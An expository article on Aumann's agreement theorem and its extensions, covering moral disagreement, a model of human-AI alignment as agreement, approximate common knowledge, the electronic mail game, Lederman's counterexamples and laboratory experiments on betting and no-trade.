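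People can also use suspicion as an excuse not to update. Van Binsbergen worried in the podcast that they do this by attributing bad intentions to whoever disagrees with them. A difference in goals justifies ignoring someone's estimate only if it gives that person a reason to misstate it. If Bob had no say in whether the market opened, Ann would gain nothing by misleading him, and her estimate would be as informative as a friend's.

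### Moral disagreement

It is less clear whether a moral disagreement is a difference in beliefs or in goals. Cowen and Hanson apply the theory to any dispute in which people agree on what the answer would be in each possible world and disagree only about which world is actual. Their examples include the age of a car, the correctness of quantum mechanics and whether God created the universe. They extend it to morality only "when people believe there are objectively correct answers to moral questions".

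Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about the death penalty. Part of their dispute may be about whether it deters murder, which is a factual question, so the theorem applies to it. They might agree on how likely it is to deter murder and still disagree about whether the state may execute people.

If both think this second question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, they can assign probabilities to "execution is wrong". If they also have a common prior and their probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. The argument requires only that both treat the question as having a correct answer, whether or not it has one.

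Many philosophers hold that a basic moral truth would be true in every possible world. If so, there is no possible state in which it is false, and so nothing to be uncertain about. Logical truths raise the same problem. Cowen and Hanson note that theorists can handle it by including "impossible possible states", which can't occur but which a person with limited reasoning ability can't rule out. Theorists could do the same for moral truths.

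If Ann and Bob instead use "wrong" to express their own disapproval, there is no single event for them to disagree about. They can both be certain that she disapproves of executions and he doesn't, and the theorem gives neither of them a reason to change. If one of them believes in objective moral answers and the other doesn't, they also disagree about what kind of question they are discussing.

The common prior is also a more demanding assumption here. People who disagree about a car can usually say what evidence would settle the matter. But two people may have all the same evidence about whether punishment is good in itself, and if they still give different probabilities, differences in information can't explain the disagreement.

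### Agreement as a model of AI alignment

The difference between agreeing about goals and sharing them matters in a recent application of the theorem. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) uses agreement to study how much communication it would take to align AI systems with human preferences. Nayebi drops the assumption of a common prior because we can't expect an AI system to start with the same prior as every person it works with.

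In the model, N agents, some human and some artificial, work on M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and an objective f, which gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The agents exchange messages, such as their current expectation of f, and update on what they hear. For a human called Alice and a robot called Rob, agreement on a task means that

Pr( |Alice's expected f − Rob's expected f| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ

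ε is the largest gap the agents will tolerate, and δ limits how often they may exceed it. Each agent calculates the expectation from their own prior and information. With more agents or tasks, the condition must hold for every pair of agents on every task.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that in some cases any method of communication needs at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should focus on a short list of objectives.

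The bound is modest unless the numbers are enormous. For two agents, a million objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 27 million bits, or just over three megabytes, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows exponentially, for example if every possible situation needs its own objective.

In the other direction, Nayebi gives a procedure that is meant to reach agreement within a number of messages on the order of

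M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

For two agents and one task, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The agents first exchange messages until a single prior could account for all their current beliefs, and then continue as if they had started from that prior. The D term comes from the first step. Aaronson had shown that people who already have a common prior can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on D.

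The first step doesn't seem to work for agents who differ only in their priors. Suppose Alice and Rob have no private information and assign rain probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Neither announcement rules out any state, so they stay at 0.7 and 0.3 however many messages they send. Nayebi's proof relies on the claim that continued disagreement must eventually produce a message that surprises someone, which is true of agents with a common prior but not of these two. They can agree only if at least one of them abandons their prior, which conditionalization never requires. This problem doesn't affect the general lower bound.

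Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power and noisy messages. These agents must be able to score any state and sample from each other's priors. The time bound grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents with a common prior, one task and very loose tolerances, the bound is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one procedure, so a better procedure might be much faster. But Nayebi also proves that every procedure of the same general type can need exponentially many samples when the agents differ over a very rare state.

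Nayebi presents the model as a best case. The main results assume that agents are rational, that messages arrive intact and that everyone knows what everyone else could have learned. The model leaves out strategic misreporting, which can only make agreement harder. Nayebi also leaves open which short list of objectives would be enough for safety.

The definition of agreement sets a further limit, because the objectives are given in advance and Alice and Rob only estimate them. Suppose f measures how much Alice would enjoy a holiday. Once they agree, Rob can predict her enjoyment about as well as she can, but the definition doesn't require him to choose the holiday she would enjoy most. A travel agent on commission could agree with her about every score and still book the hotel that pays him the most. Nayebi notes that f can instead record whether an action is the best one under a given utility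 function. Rob would then agree with Alice about which action is best by that standard, but their agreement wouldn't give him a reason to take it.

Some other models supply that reason by assumption. For example, Nayebi discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a robot both receive rewards according to the human's reward function, but the robot doesn't know that function at first. Communication can teach the robot what the human wants, but the robot has a reason to act on it only because the designers gave it the human's reward.

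## When knowledge is less than perfect (from 1989)

Common knowledge requires certainty. If Ann thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Bob misheard her posterior, her posterior isn't common knowledge and Aumann's theorem doesn't apply. The theorem would be of little use if such a small doubt could let people disagree by any amount. Economists have therefore asked how far apart two people's posteriors can be when each is only nearly certain of the other's. They have also asked what happens when people are wrong or confused about their own knowledge.

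### Common p-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet answered the question about near-certainty in 1989 by replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, build up the definition in three steps:

1. A person p-believes an event if her posterior for it is at least p.
2. An event is p-evident if everyone p-believes it whenever it occurs.
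3. An event is common p-belief at a state if that state belongs to some p-evident event Z, and everyone p-believes the original event throughout Z.

When an event is common p-belief, each person gives it a probability of at least p, each also gives a probability of at least p to the others doing so, and the same holds at every higher level.

Monderer and Samet proved that if two people have a common prior and their posteriors for A are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman halved this bound to 1 − p in 1996. If p is 0.99, Ann and Bob can disagree by at most one percentage point.

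An example with a ten-sided die shows that Neeman's bound can't be improved. Bob is told whether the roll is a 10, and Ann is told nothing. Suppose the roll is 4. Ann's probability for a 10 is 0.1 and Bob's is 0. Bob knows both numbers. Ann is 90% sure that Bob's is 0, because it would be 1 if the roll were a 10. Let Z be the event that the roll is 9 or less. Whenever Z occurs, Bob is certain of it and Ann gives it probability 0.9, so the two posteriors are common 0.9-belief. They differ by 0.1, which equals Neeman's bound of 1 − p when p is 0.9.

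The proof adapts Aumann's averaging. Call Ann's posterior q and Bob's r, and let C be the event that these two numbers are common p-belief. (In the example, C is the event that the roll is 9 or less.)

1. Let D be the union of all Ann's cells in which she p-believes C. Her posterior is q in every one of them, so the probability of A given D is q.
2. C lies inside D and makes up at least a share p of it. Let c be the probability of A given C. Then q is at least p × c, because A has at least that much probability within D.
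3. The same reasoning applied to "not A" shows that 1 − q is at least p × (1 − c). So q lies between p × c and p × c + (1 − p).
4. Bob's r lies between the same two numbers, which are 1 − p apart.

### The electronic mail game

Near-certainty about beliefs does not always allow people to act together. In a well-known example that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, Ann and Bob each choose A or B. Conditions are normal with probability 3/4 and special with probability 1/4.

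| | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | Each gains $10 | Nothing | Whoever chose B loses $20, the other gets nothing |
| Special conditions | Nothing | Each gains $10 | Whoever chose B loses $20, the other gets nothing |

(The amounts and probabilities are illustrative.) Only Ann sees the conditions. If they are special, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent. On average, the two computers send a hundred messages in total.

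If conditions were commonly known to be special, both players could safely choose B, but neither ever does when the computers handle the communication. Ann chooses A in normal conditions, because choosing B then can't leave her better off and may leave her much worse off. If Bob's computer has sent nothing, he is 99.7% sure that conditions are normal, so he chooses A too.

Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message or Bob's reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. If her message got lost, Bob has sent nothing and will choose A. Choosing B would therefore lose her about $5 on average, even if Bob would choose B in the other case, so she chooses A. The same reasoning then applies to Bob if his computer has sent one message, to Ann if hers has sent two, and so on. Even after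 fifty messages, when both know that conditions are special and know that the other knows, to dozens of levels, they both choose A.

Rubinstein's result is compatible with Monderer and Samet's because the two use different measures of closeness to common knowledge. Rubinstein's players have many levels of mutual knowledge, but whoever is waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely than not that their own last message failed. An event such as "the computers sent at least fifty messages" is therefore p-evident only for p up to 0.4975, and "conditions are special" is not common p-belief for any higher p. With these payoffs, the players could sensibly choose B if "conditions are special" were common 3/4-belief.

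A single broadcast would work better than all the confirmations. Suppose a loudspeaker announces special conditions when they occur, and each player independently has a 99% chance of hearing the announcement. A player who hears it is 99% sure that the other did too. The event that both heard it is then 0.99-evident, and both can choose B.

As p approaches , beliefs approach agreement gradually, but actions change abruptly. A posterior is an average over states, so an improbable state has little effect on it. A player switches between A and B as soon as the expected gain changes sign, and that switch can make the other player switch too. The chance that conditions are special and the first message gets lost is only 1 in 400, but Bob's choice in that case determines what both players do after fifty messages.

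### Noisy messages and looser kinds of belief

In 2026, Pawlowitsch and colleagues split closeness to common knowledge into two parts. They start with an event B that marks out roughly what Ann and Bob have in common. Each of them must be able to determine whether some event very similar to B has occurred, where the mismatch has at most δ times the probability of B. And at most a share ε of B may lie outside the event that they are supposed to know. That event is then "(δ, ε)-common knowledge" on B. If the two posteriors are (δ, ε)-common knowledge and 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the gap between them is at most

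(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ)

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, this comes to about 0.11. In the ten-sided die example, B can contain all ten rolls. Then δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, and the bound again equals the gap of 0.1 exactly. One can convert either measure into the other with some loss of precision, but this measure also covers continuous quantities.

Another result applies to people who state their opinions roughly. If it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior lies in one range and Bob's in another, the ranges must overlap. For example, it can't be common knowledge that Ann is at 60–80% and Bob is at 30–50%.

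Pawlowitsch and colleagues also let people exchange posteriors through a noisy channel, such as a bad telephone line. If the error in each message has a variance of at most ε, the average squared gap between their eventual estimates of a quantity X is at most 2√(ε × Var(X)). Suppose X is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, with a prior probability of 1/2. If the errors are typically one percentage point, the typical gap is at most ten percentage points. The actual gap may be much smaller, since listeners could average out errors that are independent from one message to the next.

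Pacuit and Yang ask which properties of probability the bound on disagreement depends on. They replace probabilities with "plausibility values", which need not be numbers and may not all be comparable. For ordinary probability, the core of the bound is a fact about overlapping events. If each of two events has a probability of at least p given the other, then the probability of A given one event differs from the probability of A given the other by at most 1 − p.

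Pacuit and Yang prove versions of this for values that people can add and subtract in a suitable way. One of their conditions generalizes Aumann's averaging step. If the plausibility of A lies between two values given each of several events that don't overlap, it must also lie between those values given the union of the events. Their proofs also need either a form of multiplication or two further conditions on how values compare. Several theories of belief meet these requirements, including some that let people update on events they had given probability zero. For theories that don't meet them, the agreement theorem usually fails or becomes trivial.

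### People who don't notice what they don't know

All these results still assume that each person's information forms a partition, which means that people always know when they don't know something. Geanakoplos gives an example where this fails. Suppose a decaying ozone layer would give off gamma rays. If scientists detected the rays, they would investigate and discover the decay. If there were no rays, they might never think to look for them, and so never infer that the ozone was intact. They would then consider only decay possible when the ozone was decaying, but both decay and no decay possible when it was intact. These two sets of possibilities overlap, so they don't form a partition.

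Samet showed in 1990 that Aumann's theorem still holds when people don't always know that they don't know something, as long as they know only true things and know that they know them. The second requirement is called positive introspection.

The losing bet that Ann always took in Geanakoplos's example helps explain why. Her overlapping sets were {a, b}, {b} and {b, c}, and the three states had probabilities of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Suppose her posterior for some event A were q in all three sets. Both of the larger sets include b, but her posterior given {b} alone is also q, so one can subtract it once:

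P(A) = q × (5/7 + 5/7 − 3/7) = q

This is the same conclusion as for a partition, so she can't agree to disagree with Bob. But she still takes the bet, which wins a dollar at b and loses one otherwise. Weighted by probability, her expected gain is 1/7 from {a, b}, 1/7 from {b, c} and 3/7 from {b}. All three are positive, but her expected gain over all the states is 1/7 + 1/7 − 3/7 = −1/7. Agreement still holds because subtraction preserves an equality between posteriors, but subtracting one gain from others can leave a loss.

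Geanakoplos found that common knowledge of disagreement requires more serious errors than common knowledge of a bet. The mildest errors allow people to bet in equilibrium without common knowledge that they are betting. Lederman's dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* (2014) later showed that Geanakoplos's agreement theorem was false as stated, and corrected it with a slightly different condition. This does not affect Samet's case.

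Agreement can fail if people lack positive introspection. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman (2015) imagines an experimenter who picks a rectangle at random and shows it from a distance to Clarisse, who can't detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. A simplified version has six rectangles, and A is the event that the height is 10 or 11.5 cm.

| Rectangle shown (height × width, cm) | Other rectangles Clarisse can't rule out | Her probability for A |
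|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 10.5 × 10.5 | 1/2 |
| 10 × 11 | 10.5 × 10.5 | 1/2 |
| 10.5 × 10.5 | 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 11 × 10.5 | 1/2 |
| 11 × 10.5 | 10.5 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10, 11.5 × 11 | 1/2 |
| 11.5 × 10 | 11 × 10.5 | 1/2 |
| 11.5 × 11 | 11 × 10.5 | 1/2 |

Walter knows how the experiment works but sees nothing, so he gives A a probability of 4/6 = 2/3. It is common knowledge that Clarisse's probability is 1/2 and Walter's is 2/3. If the rectangle is 10 × 10, Clarisse knows that it isn't 11 × 10.5. But she can't rule out 10.5 × 10.5, and if that were the rectangle, she wouldn't know that it isn't 11 × 10.5. So she doesn't know that she knows it. The subtraction that worked for Ann doesn't work for Clarisse, because the overlaps between Clarisse's sets aren't themselves among her sets.

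### Four premises that Aumann left unstated

Aumann's own summary of his theorem mentions only a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors. Lederman points out that the proof also relies on four other things being common knowledge:

- **The prior:** which prior the people share.
- **Updating:** that each of them conditionalizes on it.
- **Introspection:** that each of them knows what they know.
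- **Truth:** that each of them updates only on truths.

These premises are easy to miss because modelers usually impose their assumptions at every state, and whatever holds at every state is common knowledge in the model. Lederman instead lets the assumptions hold at the actual state but fail at some others, which people may be unable to rule out. He shows that disagreement is possible if any one of the four premises fails, even if nobody is making a mistake.

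In his example for the first premise, two people called Evens and Odds consider the roll of a die. Evens learns which pair contains the roll: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6. Odds learns whether the roll is 3 or less. Evens always treats the six numbers as equally likely. Odds does too if the roll is 3 or less. If it is higher, though, he has a different prior, which gives 5 a probability of 4/9 and every other number 1/9. (A full description of a state can include what prior a person has.)

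Suppose the roll is 1, and A is the event that the roll is even. Each pair contains one even number, so Evens's posterior is 1/2 whatever the roll. Odds knows that the roll is 1, 2 or 3, so his posterior is 1/3. If the roll were 4, 5 or 6, his posterior would be (1/9 + 1/9) divided by 6/9, which is also 1/3. Both posteriors are therefore common knowledge. At the actual state, Evens and Odds have the same prior and both conditionalize correctly, but they disagree.

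Odds and Evens disagree because they don't have common knowledge that they share a prior. Odds knows that they do, but he can't rule out a 3. If the roll were a 3, Evens couldn't rule out a 4, where Odds would have the other prior. If Odds had the ordinary prior whatever the roll, his posterior at a high roll would be 2/3, so it wouldn't be common knowledge that his posterior is 1/3.

Common knowledge that two people have the same prior isn't enough either. In another of Lederman's examples, they share a prior at every state, but which prior they share varies from state to state. They have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which one, and their posteriors are 2/3 and 1/2. Lederman thinks rational people could easily be in this position. Even if there is only one rational prior, he says, it would be overconfident to be certain whether it gives a speculative theory in physics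 less than a 50% chance.

The other examples work similarly. Arnheim and Diotima share a known prior and both conditionalize correctly, but Arnheim can't rule out a state in which Diotima conditionalizes incorrectly. Their posteriors for the same event are 1/3 and 1/2. For the introspection premise, Lederman adds two outcomes to Clarisse's experiment. In both, a card narrows down the possibilities and she knows exactly what she knows. She and Walter disagree even when she sees the card, because he can't tell that she has seen it.

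The example for truth is the closest to everyday life. The shared prior makes two states, α and β, equally likely. One person, Yes, is certain of β at both states and so gives it a probability of 1. The other, Maybe, has no information and gives it 1/2. Both probabilities are commonly believed, and because the actual state is β, neither person has a false belief. They can disagree because Maybe thinks that Yes could be mistaken.

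A short calculation limits how far apart such people can be. Suppose only one person's reliability is in doubt. Given what is common knowledge, let β be the probability, under the shared prior, of the states in which that person would have the wrong prior, the wrong information or the wrong way of updating. If the person is in fact reliable, with posterior r, then the other person's posterior is

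q = (1 − β) × r + β × x

where x is the probability of A in the unreliable states. So q and r differ by at most β. For Evens and Odds, β is 1/2, x is 2/3 and the gap is 1/6. If the prior gave Yes only a 10% chance of being mistaken, Maybe would be at 0.9 and the gap would be 0.1. A slight suspicion that the other person is unreliable can therefore explain only a slight disagreement.

Lederman grants that his examples of unknown priors and unreliable updating feel artificial, and they depend on probabilities chosen so that both posteriors stay constant. But a single counterexample is enough for his main purpose. Some economists have argued that public disagreement between rational people shows that they have different priors. That doesn't follow unless the other four premises also hold. (Whether people ought to share a prior is a separate dispute.)

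### Does anyone have common knowledge?

In his 2015 paper, Lederman accepts for the sake of argument that scientists and jurors have common knowledge of each other's opinions. *Uncommon Knowledge* gives reasons to doubt that they do. Nobody consciously thinks through an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs, so defenders of common knowledge usually argue that it best explains how people behave. Lederman argues that simpler explanations are better.

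In a standard example, which resembles the electronic mail game, two generals will win if they attack together and lose if only one of them does, but they can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy's camp. The usual conclusion is that they will never attack, because no number of confirmations gives them common knowledge. Lederman finds this absurd. He imagines the generals explaining to their king that they had exchanged seventeen messages, all promising an attack, and still didn't feel ready. If real generals would attack after seventeen messages, then either common knowledge is easier to get than it seems in the story, or people can coordinate without it.

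Lederman supports the second possibility with an example of people who coordinate on something in plain view even though they can't have common knowledge of it. An argument of this kind can start from the limits of eyesight, as Clarisse's experiment does. Suppose Ann and Bob are looking at the same tree, which looks ten metres tall to Ann. For all she knows, it looks 9.9 metres tall to Bob. If it did, then for all he would know, it looks 9.8 metres tall to her. After eighty such steps, the height is down to two metres. So Ann and Bob don't have common knowledge that the tree is taller than two metres, though it obviously is. If somebody offered them a prize for both raising a hand when the tree is taller than that, they would do it without hesitation.

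The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had defended infinite series of beliefs by pointing out that we already have infinitely many tacit beliefs. Someone who believes that no human being weighs more than 2,000 pounds also believes that nobody weighs more than 2,001 pounds, or 2,002. He thought it would be harder to have six levels of belief about belief without the seventh, because the mind would have to represent a very strange possibility in which the seventh failed. Lederman replies that people can leave a possibility open without representing it. For every whole number above 100 trillion, he leaves open that there are exactly that many stars, but he has never thought about most of those numbers.

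Common p-belief doesn't always avoid the problem. If a tree looks exactly five metres tall to Ann, she may think there is at most an even chance that it looks taller than that to Bob. So "it looks taller than five metres to both of us" isn't p-evident for a high p, and the same is true of any other height. The problem disappears if Ann and Bob know in advance that the tree is either a one-metre sapling or at least nine metres tall, because the chain can't cross the gap between those heights.

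Spoken numbers are more like this second case. Nobody mistakes "seventy per cent" for "twenty per cent" through a series of tiny steps. Lederman still doubts that announcements produce common knowledge, since this would require that an announcement could never occur without everyone present knowing that it had. But if, whenever Ann and Bob both hear an announcement, each is 99% sure that the other heard it too, their posteriors can be common 0.99-belief. His doubts therefore count heavily against applying Aumann's exact theorem to real people, but much less against applying the approximate versions.

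### Proofs from other ingredients

Yang and Brandenburger take Aumann's theorem apart in a different way. They replace the common prior and the partitions with four smaller assumptions:

1. Each person has a probability for every event given each thing they might learn, and these conditional probabilities are consistent with each other.
2. People are certain of their own probabilities.
3. If someone would be certain of an event after learning something, that event also counts as something they might learn.
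4. Given the most precise event at the actual state that both people might learn, they assign the same probabilities.

If these conditions hold, and it is common certainty that Alice assigns A probability q and Bob assigns it probability r, then q = r.

The fourth assumption replaces the common prior and is much weaker. In one example, there are four states, a, b, c and d. Alice starts out certain that the state is a or b, and Bob starts out certain that it is c or d. Each considers their two states equally likely, so their priors do not overlap. The state is a, and both learn that it is a or b. Bob had given this event a probability of zero, but he already held that a and b would be equally likely if it happened. Alice thinks the same, so both now assign a probability of 1/2 to a. Aumann's proof uses the common prior only for the probability of A given M, so it too requires agreement only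 about what to think given what is common knowledge.

The third assumption deals with the example from the same paper in which Alice became certain of b, Bob became certain of c, and both were certain that they disagreed. Once b counts as something Alice might learn and c as something Bob might learn, their disagreement is no longer common certainty. The change also reveals a conflict that wasn't visible in the original description. Both people might now learn exactly that the state is b or c, and given this, Alice would be certain of b and Bob of c. The fourth assumption must therefore hold with these events included. Yang and Brandenburger don't claim that their set of assumptions is the smallest possible, and they leave open whether the theorem needs the second.

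Physicists have asked whether the theorem needs states. In quantum theory, it is controversial whether a measurement reveals a fact that was already there, and one measurement can disturb the result of another. Cepollaro and Di Biagio (2026), in *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology*, avoid both problems by using only measurement results. Alice gets one result, Bob gets another, and both want to predict a third. If they share a probability for every combination of the three results and each conditionalizes on their own result, Aumann's proof works with these combinations in place of states. The proof doesn't depend on the order of the measurements or on the theory that supplied the probabilities.

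Earlier work had seemed to show that people could agree to disagree in some hypothetical theories that go beyond quantum mechanics. Cepollaro and Di Biagio explain that the people in those examples assign probabilities to the results of measurements that nobody carries out, so a single set of probabilities need not cover all the results. They think the theorem could really fail in "Wigner's friend" experiments, in which one observer measures something inside a sealed laboratory while another treats the whole laboratory, including the first observer, as a quantum system. Physicists dispute whether the two observers' results can have joint probabilities in these experiments.

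## Laboratory tests of betting and opinion exchange (from 1990)

When two people disagree in ordinary life, nobody can check whether they started from the same prior. An experimenter can try to give everyone the same prior by showing them the urns, explaining how the draws will work and telling each person what kind of clue the others will get. If people still disagree or bet against each other, mistakes in reasoning become a more likely explanation than different priors.

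### Pooling opinions

McKelvey and Page, who had already studied what groups learn from a summary of their opinions, ran one of the earliest tests. In *Public and Private Information* (1990), they gave people private information, let them act on it, published a statistic summarizing everyone's actions, and let them act again. Perfect Bayesians would repeat this process until they had pooled everything they knew. The participants roughly followed this pattern but pooled only part of their information.

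Cowen and Hanson cite a 2004 experiment by Hanson and Nelson, without giving figures, as evidence that people in the laboratory can publicly predict which way others will disagree with them. Rational people with a common prior can't do this.

Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) show in more detail where pooling fails in *Diverging Opinions*. They ran eight sessions with six students each. Each session had three sets. In each set, they picked one of four urns at random, and the students bet on which group the urn belonged to.

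| Urn | First compartment | Second compartment | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 green, 1 red | 3 white, 1 black | 1 |
| B | 1 green, 3 red | 1 white, 3 black | 1 |
| C | 3 green, 1 red | 1 white, 3 black | 2 |
| D | 1 green, 3 red | 3 white, 1 black | 2 |

Each student first saw one private draw from the red and green compartment. On its own, this draw was useless, because each group had one mostly red urn and one mostly green one. Fourteen public draws followed, and in half the sets all of them came from the black and white compartment.

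Suppose the public draws make it clear that the second compartment is mostly white, so the urn is A or D. A student who saw a green ball then gives Group 1 a probability of 3/4, and one who saw a red ball gives it 1/4. Both started at 1/2 and updated correctly on the same public evidence, but their probabilities diverged. The students' bets followed this pattern, and their disagreement grew as the draws went on.

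Andreoni and Mylovanov then showed everyone how many bets the six students had placed in total on each group, and let them bet once more. If all six had bet rationally and knew this about each other, they would have learned enough from the totals to agree. They still disagreed in 9 of the 24 sets. Only 16 of the 144 final decisions went against the majority, but the number rose with experience, from two in the first set to five in the second and nine in the third. Most bets had been on the right group in 21 of the 24 sets.

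On average, students gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight they gave other people's. About a fifth of the students had favoured one group after the first, useless draw, and these students weighted their own bets more than ten times as heavily as other people's. Among those who had bet correctly at that stage, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Andreoni and Mylovanov note that a 2010 analysis of many experiments in which people guess one after another also found that participants weight their own information about twice as heavily as other people's.

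In the other half of the sets, the public draws came from both compartments, and disagreement faded as the evidence accumulated. Students therefore accepted evidence they saw directly but discounted it when they had to infer it from other people's choices. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that people are too sceptical of others' decision-making. Some scepticism was reasonable, since a fifth of the students did make an obvious error. But the experiment can't distinguish students who doubted the others from students who never considered what the others' bets revealed. It also gave students only one chance to respond to the totals, so we don't know whether they would have agreed after a longer exchange.

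### Trading when nobody should

In Carrillo and Palfrey's *No Trade* (2007), 86 Princeton students traded an asset in pairs over twenty rounds. In each round, the buyer and the seller both received a private whole number from 0 to 100. Depending on the session, the asset was worth the average, the lower or the higher of the two numbers. In some sessions the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused it, and in others both wrote down a price at the same time. Rational people would never trade in this experiment, because the two numbers together fix the asset's value, which leaves no risk to insure against, and whatever one person gains from a trade the other loses.

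The students traded in 17% to 32% of rounds, depending on the version. The published paper, *No trade* (2011), gives 19% to 35%. Even naive people have almost no reason to trade when the seller's number is higher, which happens about half the time. In rounds where the buyer's number was higher, the students traded 32% to 58% of the time.

Because of this, sellers lost money on average in five of the six versions. Suppose the asset is worth the average of the two numbers, and the seller's number is 40. She expects the buyer's to be about 50, so she values the asset at 45, and a price of 55 looks profitable. But buyers with high numbers are the most likely to accept. If only those with numbers above 70 do, the asset is worth 62.5 on average in the sales she makes, and she loses 7.5. To be sure of not losing, she would have to ask for 70, the most the asset could be worth. About 70% of the students'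 asking prices were too low to be safe in this sense.

Carrillo and Palfrey compared these results with cursed equilibrium, a model that the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2005. In this model, "cursed" people know how often others will accept a deal but ignore how that decision depends on what the others know. The extreme form of the model matched prices and trading rates reasonably well in the sessions where sellers named a price. Carrillo and Palfrey could not solve it for the other sessions.

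The same kind of error appears in a game without prices. In *The Compromise Game*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2009) gave two players hidden strengths and let each choose to fight or compromise. If either fights, the stronger player gets a high payoff and the weaker a low one. If both compromise, each gets something in between. The strongest players should fight, so anyone who gets a compromise is facing a weaker opponent than average. This makes fighting more attractive to the next strongest players, and the same reasoning extends down to the weakest. Rational players would always fight, but the players in the experiment often compromised.

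Other researchers have offered people simple bets with fixed stakes, much like Milgrom and Stokey's one-dollar bet on the harvest. Carrillo and Palfrey report that three such studies, by Sonsino and colleagues in 2001, Sovic in 2004 and Camerer and colleagues in 2006, all found substantial betting where theory predicts none.

People probably bet for other reasons besides failing to think about the other person. Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues (2015), in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, studied bets in which the two sides together lose money. They found a high rate of betting even when a loss-averse person who reasoned only one step ahead should have refused. Random error or enjoyment of betting could help explain this.

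The evidence on whether experience reduces trade is mixed. Carrillo and Palfrey's students learned their opponent's number after every round and played both roles, yet trade fell between the first ten rounds and the last ten in only four of the six versions, and rose in the other two. *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2008) found more improvement. Its participants received clues about an asset's value and then set prices at which they would buy from or sell to the others. They didn't realise at first that they shouldn't trade, but they came closer to not trading as they saw what happened in the market. Both groups received feedback, so feedback alone doesn't guarantee that people learn to stop trading.

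Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran three series of markets, and in two of them trading pooled the participants' information efficiently. In one of these two, all the participants had identical preferences, so private information was their only obvious reason to trade. Milgrom and Stokey had left open how information gets into prices if rational people won't trade on it. In that series, it seems to have got there through trades that fully rational people would have refused.

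### Which mistake people make

In a series of laboratory markets, Hales (2009, *Are investors really willing to agree to disagree?*) found that people speculated largely because they ignored what other traders' actions revealed about value. Hales thinks they did so because they didn't consider the other traders' perspective at all. But someone who considered it and thought the others were fools might trade the same way, and so might someone who was overconfident or careless.

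In *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, Magnani and Oprea (2026) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They recruited 250 people online. Suppose Ann has a red item and Bob has a blue one. A computer has picked one of the two colours at random. The item of that colour is worth $10 and the other is worth $2. Ann and Bob each get a clue about the colour that has a 70% chance of being right. They then decide separately whether to swap. If both agree, they swap and each pays a $2 fee.

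Suppose Ann's clue is "blue". Based on this clue alone, she has a 70% chance of gaining $8 and a 30% chance of losing $8, so she expects to gain $1.20 after the $2 fee. But if Bob agrees to swap only when his clue is "red", a swap can happen only when their clues conflict. Red and blue are then equally likely, so she should expect to lose the $2 fee.

Magnani and Oprea asked each person what they would do if they saw only their own clue, and what they would do if they saw both clues, for each combination. The table describes the choices as if everyone were in Ann's position.

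| Ann's clue | Bob's clue | Share who agreed to swap |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Hidden | 66% |
| Blue | Red | 32% |
| Red | Blue | 18% |

Showing people Bob's clue halved the rate of swapping, though they could have worked out beforehand that his clue must be "red" if he agrees. The 34-point drop measures how many people failed to make this inference. The second and third rows contain the same evidence, one clue for each colour, so anyone who weighted the clues equally would treat the two cases alike. The 14-point difference shows that some people gave their own clue extra weight. The remaining 18% swapped against their own clue when they had nothing to gain, which looks like random error. Magnani and Oprea treat the 34-point and 14-point figures as minimums, because someone who makes several mistakes may swap in more than one row.

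Using a statistical model of the choices, Magnani and Oprea estimate that failing to draw the inference would by itself make everyone trade. Random error alone would produce trade about half the time, and overweighting one's own clue alone wouldn't produce any. Correcting just one of the three mistakes would have little effect, because the others would still lead people to trade.

Enjoyment doesn't explain these differences well. Someone who likes swapping for its own sake has the same reason to agree in all three rows, so enjoyment might account for some of the 18% but not for the rise to 32% or 66%. Confusion about the rules doesn't explain much either. People who answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt swapped about as often as the rest. So did people who scored well on a test of visual puzzles, though they swapped slightly more often when Bob's clue was hidden.

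To test whether people ignored Bob because they had a low opinion of him, Magnani and Oprea asked everyone to predict how many of the six puzzles another participant would solve. Those who predicted the highest scores were just as likely to miss the inference. This is evidence against the explanation that Andreoni and Mylovanov preferred, but it isn't conclusive, because Ann might expect Bob to be good at puzzles and still doubt that he will use his clue sensibly. Doubts about Bob don't explain as easily why people gave extra weight to their own clue, because the computer generated both clues and they were equally reliable.

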